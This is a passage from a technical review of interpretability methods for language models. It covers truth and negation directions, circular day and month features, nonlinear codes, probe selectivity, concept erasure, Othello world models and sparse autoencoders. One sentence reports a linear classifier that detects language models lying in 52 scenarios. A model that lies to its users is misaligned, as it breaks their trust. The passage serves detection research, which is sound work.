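Nabi cautions that the direction may detect mathematical vocabulary rather than reasoning, because a classifier that only weighted the words in each prompt reached 96 per cent accuracy. The study covers one small model and includes no interventions. The direction was also different in a version of the model trained further by reinforcement learning. The two kinds of prompt were still perfectly separable, but the cosine similarity between the old and new mean differences averaged only 0.45 across layers.

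In other cases the full probe does win. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He subtracted the activation of the false statement from that of the true one, and took the direction along which these differences were largest. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it compared with a full probe as follows:

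| Statements | AUC, one direction | AUC, full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from two different datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model hasn't learned the facts and when the facts are of different kinds. But the full probe is again only one direction, so its advantage shows that his method missed the best direction, not that truth needs two. The large gap for the mixed data does suggest that the difference between true and false statements points in different directions for different material. The gap between the first two rows is too small to conclude much about the effect of having learned the facts.

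The comparison also depends on where the researcher reads the activations. Vicidomini ended every statement with a full stop and read the activation there. When he omitted it, the last token was the word that made the statement true or false, and the average gap across six models shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. The direction could then partly reflect the answer word instead of the model's assessment of the statement.

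To learn more, researchers need to test one direction on several kinds of text at once, or study an attribute with more than two values. For example, they can test whether a single direction for truth works on both affirmative and negated statements.

### Truth and negation

Probes trained to recognise true statements often fail on statements that contain "not". One might conclude that the network has no general representation of truth, or that it has separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions that both kinds of statement share. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

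h ≈ m + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where m is the mean activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but for negated ones it runs the opposite way.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart, because there p is always +1. It learns their sum, t_G + t_P. Suppose that t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1), and ignore m:

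| Statement | τ | τp | Reading along t_G + t_P | Reading along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The probe separates the affirmative statements perfectly and gives both negated ones a reading of zero. More generally, the gap between its readings for true and false negated statements is proportional to ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖². If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe gives false negated statements higher readings than true ones. Vicidomini found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

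Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions by least squares on statements about six topics, holding out one topic at a time for testing. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G classified affirmative and negated statements about the held-out topic with high accuracy, while t_P misclassified nearly all the negated ones. t_G also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. In 52 scenarios that lead a model to lie, a linear classifier detected the lies with 93.8 per cent accuracy, according to the conference slides for *Truth is Universal*.

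It is less clear that truth itself has two dimensions. In the table, τp is +1 whenever the statement would be true without the word "not". The second direction may therefore represent a different attribute, such as whether Paris and France belong together, which coincides with truth in statements without "not". Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability were negatively correlated for negated statements, which would fit this reading. If so, the probe trained on affirmative statements mixes two attributes that its training data never separated, just as a valence probe can partly measure arousal.

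Either way, methods that find the largest pattern can pick out the wrong direction. When Vicidomini applied his method to pairs of both kinds without specifying which were negated, he obtained a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to t_P and only 0.16 to t_G.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why a network would represent truth in general. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that tracks whether the preceding text has been true can adjust how confidently it predicts the next fact. In the paper's training runs, models memorised the facts quickly, and the linear encoding of truth then emerged more slowly.

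### Days, months and irreducible features

If the truth plane holds two attributes with one direction each, does a network ever need a plane for a single attribute? *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) defined a concept in an image model as a subspace of any dimension. Far fewer of these subspaces than single directions were needed to account for the same share of the model's predictions. But a plane can always replace two directions, so a definition also has to exclude planes that only combine two separate attributes.

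Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, supply one. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a point in one or more dimensions to some of the possible inputs. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

- They are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
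- The feature is a mixture of cases that don't overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. A feature with a separate axis for each breed of dog would be an example, since a dog has only one breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close they come. The first is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The second is the largest share of points that fall within a narrow band around a line.

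In the Paris example, the truth plane is reducible. If the data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, knowing whether a statement is true doesn't help predict whether it would be true without "not", so the two coordinates are independent.

Suppose a network places the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each following day another 51.4 degrees round. Reading only the horizontal position gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. A line at another angle could give each day its own reading, but no line can keep every day next to both its neighbours, because the days at the two ends have a neighbour on only one side. The horizontal and vertical positions are also not independent, since each horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical ones.

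The definition shares a weakness with the erasure count, because it allows rotations but not the kind of mixing in Jin and colleagues' example. Suppose two independent attributes, each spread evenly between −1 and +1, lie along directions that aren't perpendicular. Their points fill a slanted parallelogram, and no rotation makes the coordinates independent. Under the definition, this counts as one irreducible feature, though a change of coordinates separates it into two. A continuous circle doesn't have this problem, because stretching or slanting it produces an ellipse, whose coordinates still depend on each other. The shape of a representation can therefore be better evidence than the number of directions. The rough circle of emotions that Sun and colleagues reported, with valence and arousal as its axes, would have to pass a similar test before it counted as a single feature.

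Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes by grouping the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examining the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 they found circles for days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century. These three groups came 9th, 15th and 28th when they ranked 1,000 groups by the two indices. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, and the circle's radius changed with it, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

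They then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it also has the circles.

For the intervention, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the activation at "Monday" to points on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. If they moved Monday to Friday, for instance, the answer to "two days from Monday" should change from Wednesday to Sunday. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only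 the five components. In these layers, then, the position on the circle contains nearly all the information about the starting day that the model uses.

Two more experiments support this reading. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation along the circle towards Sunday, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, so the model can use the space between the days. Neither experiment shows how the model adds the two days.

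They also repeated the intervention in Mistral with the sparse autoencoder's plane, which they had found without labelling the days. At layer 8, this plane worked nearly as well as the one fitted to the prompts. When they applied each plane at layer 6 without refitting, only the autoencoder's plane still changed the answers. The circle is therefore unlikely to be a product of fitting a circular probe.

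An earlier version of the paper started a debate about whether such features count as "non-linear". In the current version, Engels and colleagues separate two claims that had both been called the linear representation hypothesis: that every feature lies along a line, and that an activation is a sum of a few features out of a large number. The circles contradict only the first claim. They are linear in the sense that each lies in a plane, so a linear map can read it and the network can add it to its other features. A set of linear probes can therefore recover the day of the week, but a researcher who looked at only one direction would see that Monday and Thursday differ without seeing that the days form a cycle.

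Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't depend on what the network does with a feature. They found few interpretable irreducible features. They don't know whether networks have few such features, whether most of these features have more than two dimensions, or whether their method of grouping directions missed some.

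## Can a network hold information that no linear probe reads?

The circle for the days of the week takes two directions, but linear probes can read both. A network can also store an attribute in a way that no linear probe on a layer can read. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, is about a small network of this kind.

### The missing attribute

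The network classifies short texts. A fixed sentence encoder turns each text into 384 numbers, and five layers then compute eight yes/no attributes from them: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. A text can have several attributes. For example, "Should I eat pizza?" is a question and mentions food. The network gets each attribute right more than 95 per cent of the time. After a particular layer, seven of the attributes each have their own direction. BlueDot asked entrants to identify the eighth and work out how the network represents it.

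The activations at that layer have 64 numbers. For seven attributes, including sentiment, linear and nonlinear probes both reach an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", a linear probe scores 0.487, no better than guessing, while a small nonlinear probe scores 0.987. The information is there, but the nonlinear probe's score doesn't show what form it takes. Several simple explanations turn out to be wrong or incomplete:

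- "Country" might be a combination of two other attributes, for example true whenever exactly one of "food" and "person" is true. But none of the 63 combinations (21 pairs, each joined by "and", "or" or "exactly one") matches the country label on more than 51.2 per cent of texts.
- Texts that mention a country might cluster around a point of their own. But assigning each activation to the class with the nearer mean gives only 49.5 per cent accuracy.
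- The network might use the overall length of the activation. Texts that mention a country do have shorter activations, but length alone gives an AUC of only 0.79.

The shorter activations suggest that distance from a centre matters, perhaps only in some directions. To test this, we can give a probe the squares and products of the activation's first eight principal components. This probe reaches 0.973. A single axis reaches 0.944 alone, and its cosine similarity to the "food" direction is 0.87. The squared projection onto the food direction, on its own, predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

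The network therefore stores two attributes along one direction. The sign of the projection gives "food", and closeness to zero gives "country". This isn't a side effect of texts that mention food and countries together, because the four combinations of the two labels are about equally common in the data. An idealised version looks like this:

| Text mentions | Projection onto "food" | Squared projection |
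|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 9 |
| Country only | −1 | 1 |
| Food and country | +1 | 1 |
| Food only | +3 | 9 |

Texts that mention a country and texts that don't both have an average projection of zero. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess when the class means are equal. But among texts that mention food, those that also mention a country have lower projections, and a linear probe can separate them. Among texts that don't mention food, those that mention a country have higher projections. A probe trained on all the texts fails because these two patterns cancel.

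Strength of feeling could be stored in the same way, as distance from zero along a valence direction, but in that earlier example we couldn't tell whether the network represented strength or the probe computed it. We can be more confident that the network represents "country", because its answer depends on the text only through these 64 numbers and is nearly always right. The final layer computes each answer from a weighted sum, so "country" must become linearly readable before the output, and a researcher who probed every layer would have found it. An attribute that the network uses only in intermediate steps might never become linearly readable.

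BlueDot presents its network as an exception, so the puzzle shows only that such codes are possible. Training can also make information unreadable to linear probes without removing it from the network.

### Evidence from language models

The cases in language models are less clear-cut. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before a model starts its answer to predict whether the answer will be right. Nonlinear probes usually gave little or no improvement over linear ones. However, when GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason at length, a nonlinear probe had an AUC of 0.76 on one measure of success, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe. This could mean that longer reasoning is associated with a nonlinear code. But when the probes had to predict how often the model would succeed, rather than a yes or no, the nonlinear ones deteriorated more than the linear ones, so the information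 may just have become harder to read.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether the answers to 12 tasks could be read from the activations of six models. In 61 of the 72 model-task combinations, the researchers could read the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation. In five others, a nonlinear probe recovered the answer but the logit lens didn't. The comparison didn't include an ordinary trained linear probe, so the answer in these five may still be encoded linearly, along a direction that the output step doesn't read.

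The same problem affects the "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which is a nonlinear probe's accuracy minus the logit lens's. A large gap could mean that the network encodes the information nonlinearly, or just that it encodes it linearly in a direction the logit lens doesn't read.

### Why an unlimited probe tests little

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for using the strongest probe available, which could detect attributes that a linear probe misses. But their argument also shows why we would learn little about the network from the result.

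Let S be a text, R the activations the network computes from it, and Y a label such as valence. Write I(R; Y) for the mutual information between R and Y, which measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y. Computation cannot add information about the label, so

I(R; Y) ≤ I(S; Y).

If different texts always give different activations, we can in principle recover S from R, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts give different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved this for transformer language models under certain conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* notes that GPT-2 meets all of them.

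An unlimited probe would therefore get the same score on every layer and on the raw text. For the film review, it could reconstruct the sentence from the first layer and do all the sentiment analysis itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion. They see no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it, and they say that we would learn about language rather than about the network from a perfect probe.

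"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes measuring how much information a representation adds to a simple baseline. Its experiments used large nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in 11 languages from BERT and from fastText, which here gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT provided more information than fastText in only five languages, and the gain was always below 9 per cent. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the largest gain was 12 per cent, in English.

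In the other six languages, the gain for parts of speech was zero or negative. A negative gain should be impossible, since BERT's activations also determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to limited training data. So although they set out to use the best possible probe, their results partly measured how easily a probe could learn from the available examples. They call for a better definition of ease of extraction.

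Nonlinear probes can also do worse than linear ones when data is limited. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports this result for detecting social bias in language models' activations, with as many examples as an audit would typically have. A nonlinear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent either.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried the random-label comparison described earlier on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it fixed. "Cinema" might always be a verb, for instance, and "furious" always a plural noun. The only way to succeed is to identify the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

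| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on the real task and makes memorising harder.

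Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

The researchers don't recommend linear probes for every task. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, nonlinear probes were more accurate even after the researchers tuned all the probes for selectivity. They take this as a sign that simple probes miss some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

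A control can prevent a false discovery. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the nonlinear probe had the right answer to questions about the colour of objects among its top ten guesses 82 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But the same kind of probe scored 88 to 99 per cent on shuffled answers, doing at least as well in all six models. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), by contrast, control probes on small networks trained to match brackets scored about 24 per cent, the same as the baseline, while the real probes scored 100 per cent.

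The control has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUC. For film reviews, the shortcut might be recognizing the film, so a suitable control would give all reviews of the same film one random label.

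Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although people also have to memorise much of language, including what individual words mean. Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) examined a method that reads a model by adding a trained prompt to its input. The method scored about 94 per cent on real tags and 74 per cent on random ones, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study questions whether accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Activations contain the word's identity, which is most of what a random tag requires.

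### Usable information and the case for simple probes

Pimentel and colleagues' argument seems to imply that a network's layers achieve nothing. V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, avoids this conclusion because it counts only what a limited set of probes can extract.

In the idealised puzzle, suppose that the four kinds of text are equally common. The country label then carries one bit of information. A linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so its usable information is zero. A probe that can square the projection recovers the whole bit. By the end of the network, the later layers have made that bit usable by a linear probe too, without adding any information about the text.

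Researchers using this definition still have to choose which probes to allow, but the definition makes that choice explicit. Xu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample. The limit is higher for more flexible sets of probes, so these generally need more data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure of ease of extraction, the number of bits we would need to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number rises with the difficulty of learning the probe as well as with the probe's errors. A probe that reaches high accuracy only by memorising many exceptions would therefore score badly.

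The argument for trusting simple probes more is that they can do less of the computation themselves. Suppose a network reads a picture of "3 × 4" and prints the answer. In a layer that represents the 3 and the 4 separately, a nonlinear probe may predict 12 because the probe itself has learned to multiply. A linear probe can't multiply, so it would generally succeed only after the network had done so. Its success is therefore better evidence that the network has computed the answer.

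For the same reason, a linear probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing. When a nonlinear probe does much better, the useful next step is to find the simplest function that accounts for the gap. In the puzzle, the squared food projection scores slightly lower than the nonlinear probe (0.976 against 0.987), but it shows how the network stores "country".

### Erasing information from nonlinear probes

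The puzzle also shows why linear erasure may not be enough. In the idealised version, the class means for "country" are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. Removing the food direction would erase both "country" and "food". A nonlinear edit can remove only "country" by replacing every negative projection with −2 and every positive one with +2. This keeps the sign, which encodes "food", and removes the differences in distance from zero, which encode "country".

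An edit hides an attribute from every probe only if it makes the distribution of activations the same for each class. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) search for a subspace in which the classes are as hard to distinguish as possible and discard everything outside it. They tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies. Before erasure, a nonlinear probe identified the person's gender with 99.4 per cent accuracy. After they applied a form of LEACE and then kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, this fell to 55.9 per cent, close to the 53.5 expected from guessing. But accuracy at predicting the person's occupation also fell, from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent.

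That number doesn't show that gender occupies 600 dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that linear projection is an imprecise way to remove nonlinearly stored information and may have to discard a large subspace to do it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually and track what else is lost. They report that erasure does less damage in more capable models, whose representations separate attributes better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees and aims for stronger ones.

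Even after perfect erasure, an attribute may be recoverable when the activation is combined with other information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives an example with two independent yes/no attributes, such as "food" and "country". Suppose the edited activation records only whether exactly one of them is true. No probe can predict "country" from the activation alone, but anyone who also knows whether the text mentions food can work it out.

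### Othello and the wrong attribute

A similar combination of two attributes explains a case that researchers first took for a nonlinear representation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million sequences of legal moves in Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. The model was given only the names of the squares played, such as "E3", without the board or the rules. Yet only 0.01 per cent of its top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93 per cent before training.

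The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rates at the best layer were:

| Probe | Trained network | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The nonlinear probe couldn't have computed the board by itself, since it did little better than the linear probe on the random network. Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the nonlinear probe's output was a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

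Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same model but labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes were far more accurate with these labels, reaching 99.6 per cent, slightly more than the 98.7 per cent that nonlinear probes had reached with the old labels.

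Suppose "mine" lies at +1 along some direction and "yours" at −1. Black discs are then at +1 and white discs at −1 on Black's turn, and the values are reversed on White's turn. Each colour averages about zero across a whole game, so a linear probe for colour fails much as the one for "country" did. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining ownership with whose turn it is. Linear probes still did better than chance with the old labels, partly because they could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones.

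The new directions also gave a simpler way to intervene. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a multiple of a single direction to the activations at every layer. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board:

| Intervention | Average errors after flipping a disc | Average errors after removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Using the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
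| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The nonlinear intervention had worked almost as well for flipping discs, so its success could not show that black and white were the wrong labels. The comparison with a random network could not show this either. Both checks correctly supported the claim that the model represents the board. However, a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a linear probe can read. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear board state in a one-layer version of the model, but changing it did not affect the model's moves as expected.

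When only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the label may combine two attributes that the network represents linearly. One way to check is to split the data by a second attribute and train a linear probe on each part. Splitting by turn makes colour linearly readable in Othello, and splitting by "food" does the same for "country" in the puzzle.

But "country" may still be the right label, because BlueDot's network has to output it, whereas the Othello model never has to output a disc's colour. And the relabelling that works for Othello fails in the idealised puzzle. Texts that mention exactly one of food and a country lie at −1 and +3, and the others lie at −3 and +1, so no single cut-off separates the two groups.

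Emotion probes could run into the Othello problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker along different directions, with no special directions for users or assistants. Suppose we train a probe for "the customer is angry" on both speakers' turns in a support conversation. The answer lies along the direction for the present speaker's anger on the customer's turns, and along the direction for the other speaker's anger on the agent's turns. If the customer and the agent are each angry half the time, independently, a linear probe that reads only these directions and whose turn it is can be right at most 87.5 per cent of the time, while a nonlinear probe could always be right. Relabelling the anger as the present speaker's or the other speaker's would remove this gap, which could otherwise be mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear code for the customer's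 anger.

### Structure across many linear probes

Linear probes can also read an attribute correctly and still miss how its parts relate. When each square is labeled "mine", "yours" or "empty", reading the Othello board takes 192 linear directions, one for each state of each of the 64 squares. The list of directions does not show that "D4 is mine" and "D4 is empty" concern the same square, or that "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" involve the same state.

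Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built this structure into the probe. It learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. Its score for a square s having state c is

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c.

B depends linearly on the activation, so once training has fixed the vectors, every score does too. The probe therefore finds only information that linear probes could find, but it also describes the 192 directions in terms of shared parts.

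The probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, and reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. A standard method of compressing the linear probes to the same size, which doesn't distinguish squares from states, reached only 85 per cent. The reduction in parameters seems to come from the structure of the board and not merely from overlap between the directions.

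The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, although the probe received no information about which squares are adjacent. About 60 per cent of the vectors closest to each square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. Some of this structure comes from the game itself. When Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, the distance between two squares in rows and columns still explained 24 per cent of the variation in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 54 per cent for the model's activations.

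Changing one square's state in this description altered the model's moves as expected. But Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model stores squares and states separately or multiplies them together. An intervention based on this probe adds a vector to the activation, as an ordinary linear intervention does, so its success doesn't show whether the model uses the shared parts or 192 related directions. The method also requires researchers to know in advance what kind of structure to look for, which is easy for a board game but much harder for the feelings expressed in a film review.

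## How can researchers find attributes nobody has labelled?

Every probe described so far needs someone to name an attribute and label examples of it. To find attributes that nobody has named, researchers can look for recurring patterns in the activations, train a language model to describe activations in words, or predict the activations from all the attributes they know and examine what the prediction misses. They still have to work out what a pattern means, or whether a description is true.

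### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. The method is based on the assumption that a model can represent a huge number of attributes but that any one text involves only a few. The film review involves cinema, acting, admiration and anger, but not chemistry or Portuguese. If each attribute has its own direction, each activation is a sum of a few directions, and researchers may be able to work out the directions from enough activations.

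Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual equations. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, z gives the amount of each, and the function σ sets most of these amounts to zero. Training minimises

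loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(z),

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and S penalises active entries. In one common version, S is a constant times the number of non-zero entries. In another, σ keeps only the k largest entries and S is zero. Without some such limit, a dictionary with more entries than the activation has numbers could copy the activation perfectly in endlessly many ways, and no entry would have to correspond to anything. Many of the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues studied used about 60 entries per token, out of 16,000 or more.

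The entries, which researchers call features, come without names, so human concepts enter only at the end of the process, when researchers label them. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test the model's description by having the model use only that description to predict whether the feature is active on other texts. Engels and colleagues tested each feature on 70 texts where it was active, from weakly to strongly, and 50 where it was inactive.

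A sensible label is weak evidence that a feature is special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of sentences that lay furthest along different directions in BERT. The annotators found a common pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 per cent for randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that lie far along almost any direction apparently have something in common. Automatic scoring doesn't solve the problem. When Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of a dictionary at random starting values and trained only the rest, its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary.

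### How a dictionary misses things

The penalty on active entries can make a feature fall silent just where we would expect it to be most active. Suppose that 20 per cent of texts are negative but not furious, 10 per cent are furious, and fury always comes with negative feeling. The dictionary could have one entry for each attribute, or it could combine them on furious texts:

| Text | Share of texts | Active entries, separate | Active entries, combined |
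|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | none | none |
| Negative, not furious | 20% | "negative" | "negative" |
| Furious | 10% | "negative", "furious" | "furious" |
| Average number of active entries | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the combined version, the direction for "furious" is the sum of the two original directions, so the reconstruction is perfect in both cases and the combined version has the lower loss. Researchers call this absorption. A detector built on the "negative" feature would miss the angriest reviews, but the feature's label would still look right because every text that activated it would be negative.

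Chanin and colleagues, who worked out this mechanism, also found a real case in Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on words that begin with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35 per cent. Shi and colleagues point out that these rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose and cover only the spelling task.

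A related problem is splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature for anger with separate ones for anger in reviews, in politics and in family arguments. These features might reflect distinctions the model makes, but the loss can favour splitting even when no such distinctions exist. Makelov and colleagues generated data from just two clusters, and a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed entries achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Small dictionaries have the opposite problem, called hedging, where one feature merges attributes that tend to occur together. If the positive texts in the training data are mostly excited, one feature may cover both valence and arousal, as the mean-difference direction did in the earlier example.

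A dictionary can also lack a feature for something that a linear probe detects easily. Adam Karvonen and others tested this on models trained on chess games, where the researchers know the true state of the board. They measured how well the best single feature detected each property of the board. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 and linear probes 0.98. Dictionaries trained on a model with random weights scored 0.11, so those trained on the chess models had captured much of what the models learned, but far from all of it.

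A dictionary can have gaps like these even when it explains most of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries on them. Two common designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. When some attributes were much more frequent than others, as in real text, these designs explained 71 per cent and found 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them frequent. Other designs recovered far more, with one finding 99.9 per cent of the directions in the first setting and the best finding 43 per cent in the second. Researchers can't make this comparison for a language model, because its true directions are unknown.

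Some attributes belong to a whole passage rather than to any one token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which reports preliminary results, describes an assistant that wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. In an ordinary dictionary, the most active features concerned digits and arithmetic. In a dictionary trained on activations averaged over whole replies, the most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A Claude model judged the averaged features the better full description of a turn in 77 per cent of cases. But they were worse for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten (74 per cent correct, against 95 per cent for the ordinary features), because averaging loses specific words. Averaging could also mix the two feelings in a review whose mood changes at "but".

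### The unexplained error

A dictionary's error is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, x − x̂. In 2024, Engels and colleagues studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317), where n is the number of dictionary entries. This gives about 31 per cent for 16,384 entries and 22 per cent for a million. If the curve holds for larger dictionaries than they tested, more than 18.6 per cent of the variance will remain unexplained however large the dictionary gets.

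Much of the error was predictable. A linear map from the activation x to the error explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary, and a linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70 to 95 per cent. Missing dictionary entries would account for some of this. If the dictionary has no entry for a unit vector u, the error contains the activation's component along u, (x · u)u, which is a linear function of x. Larger dictionaries had a smaller linearly predictable error, possibly because they included some of the missing directions.

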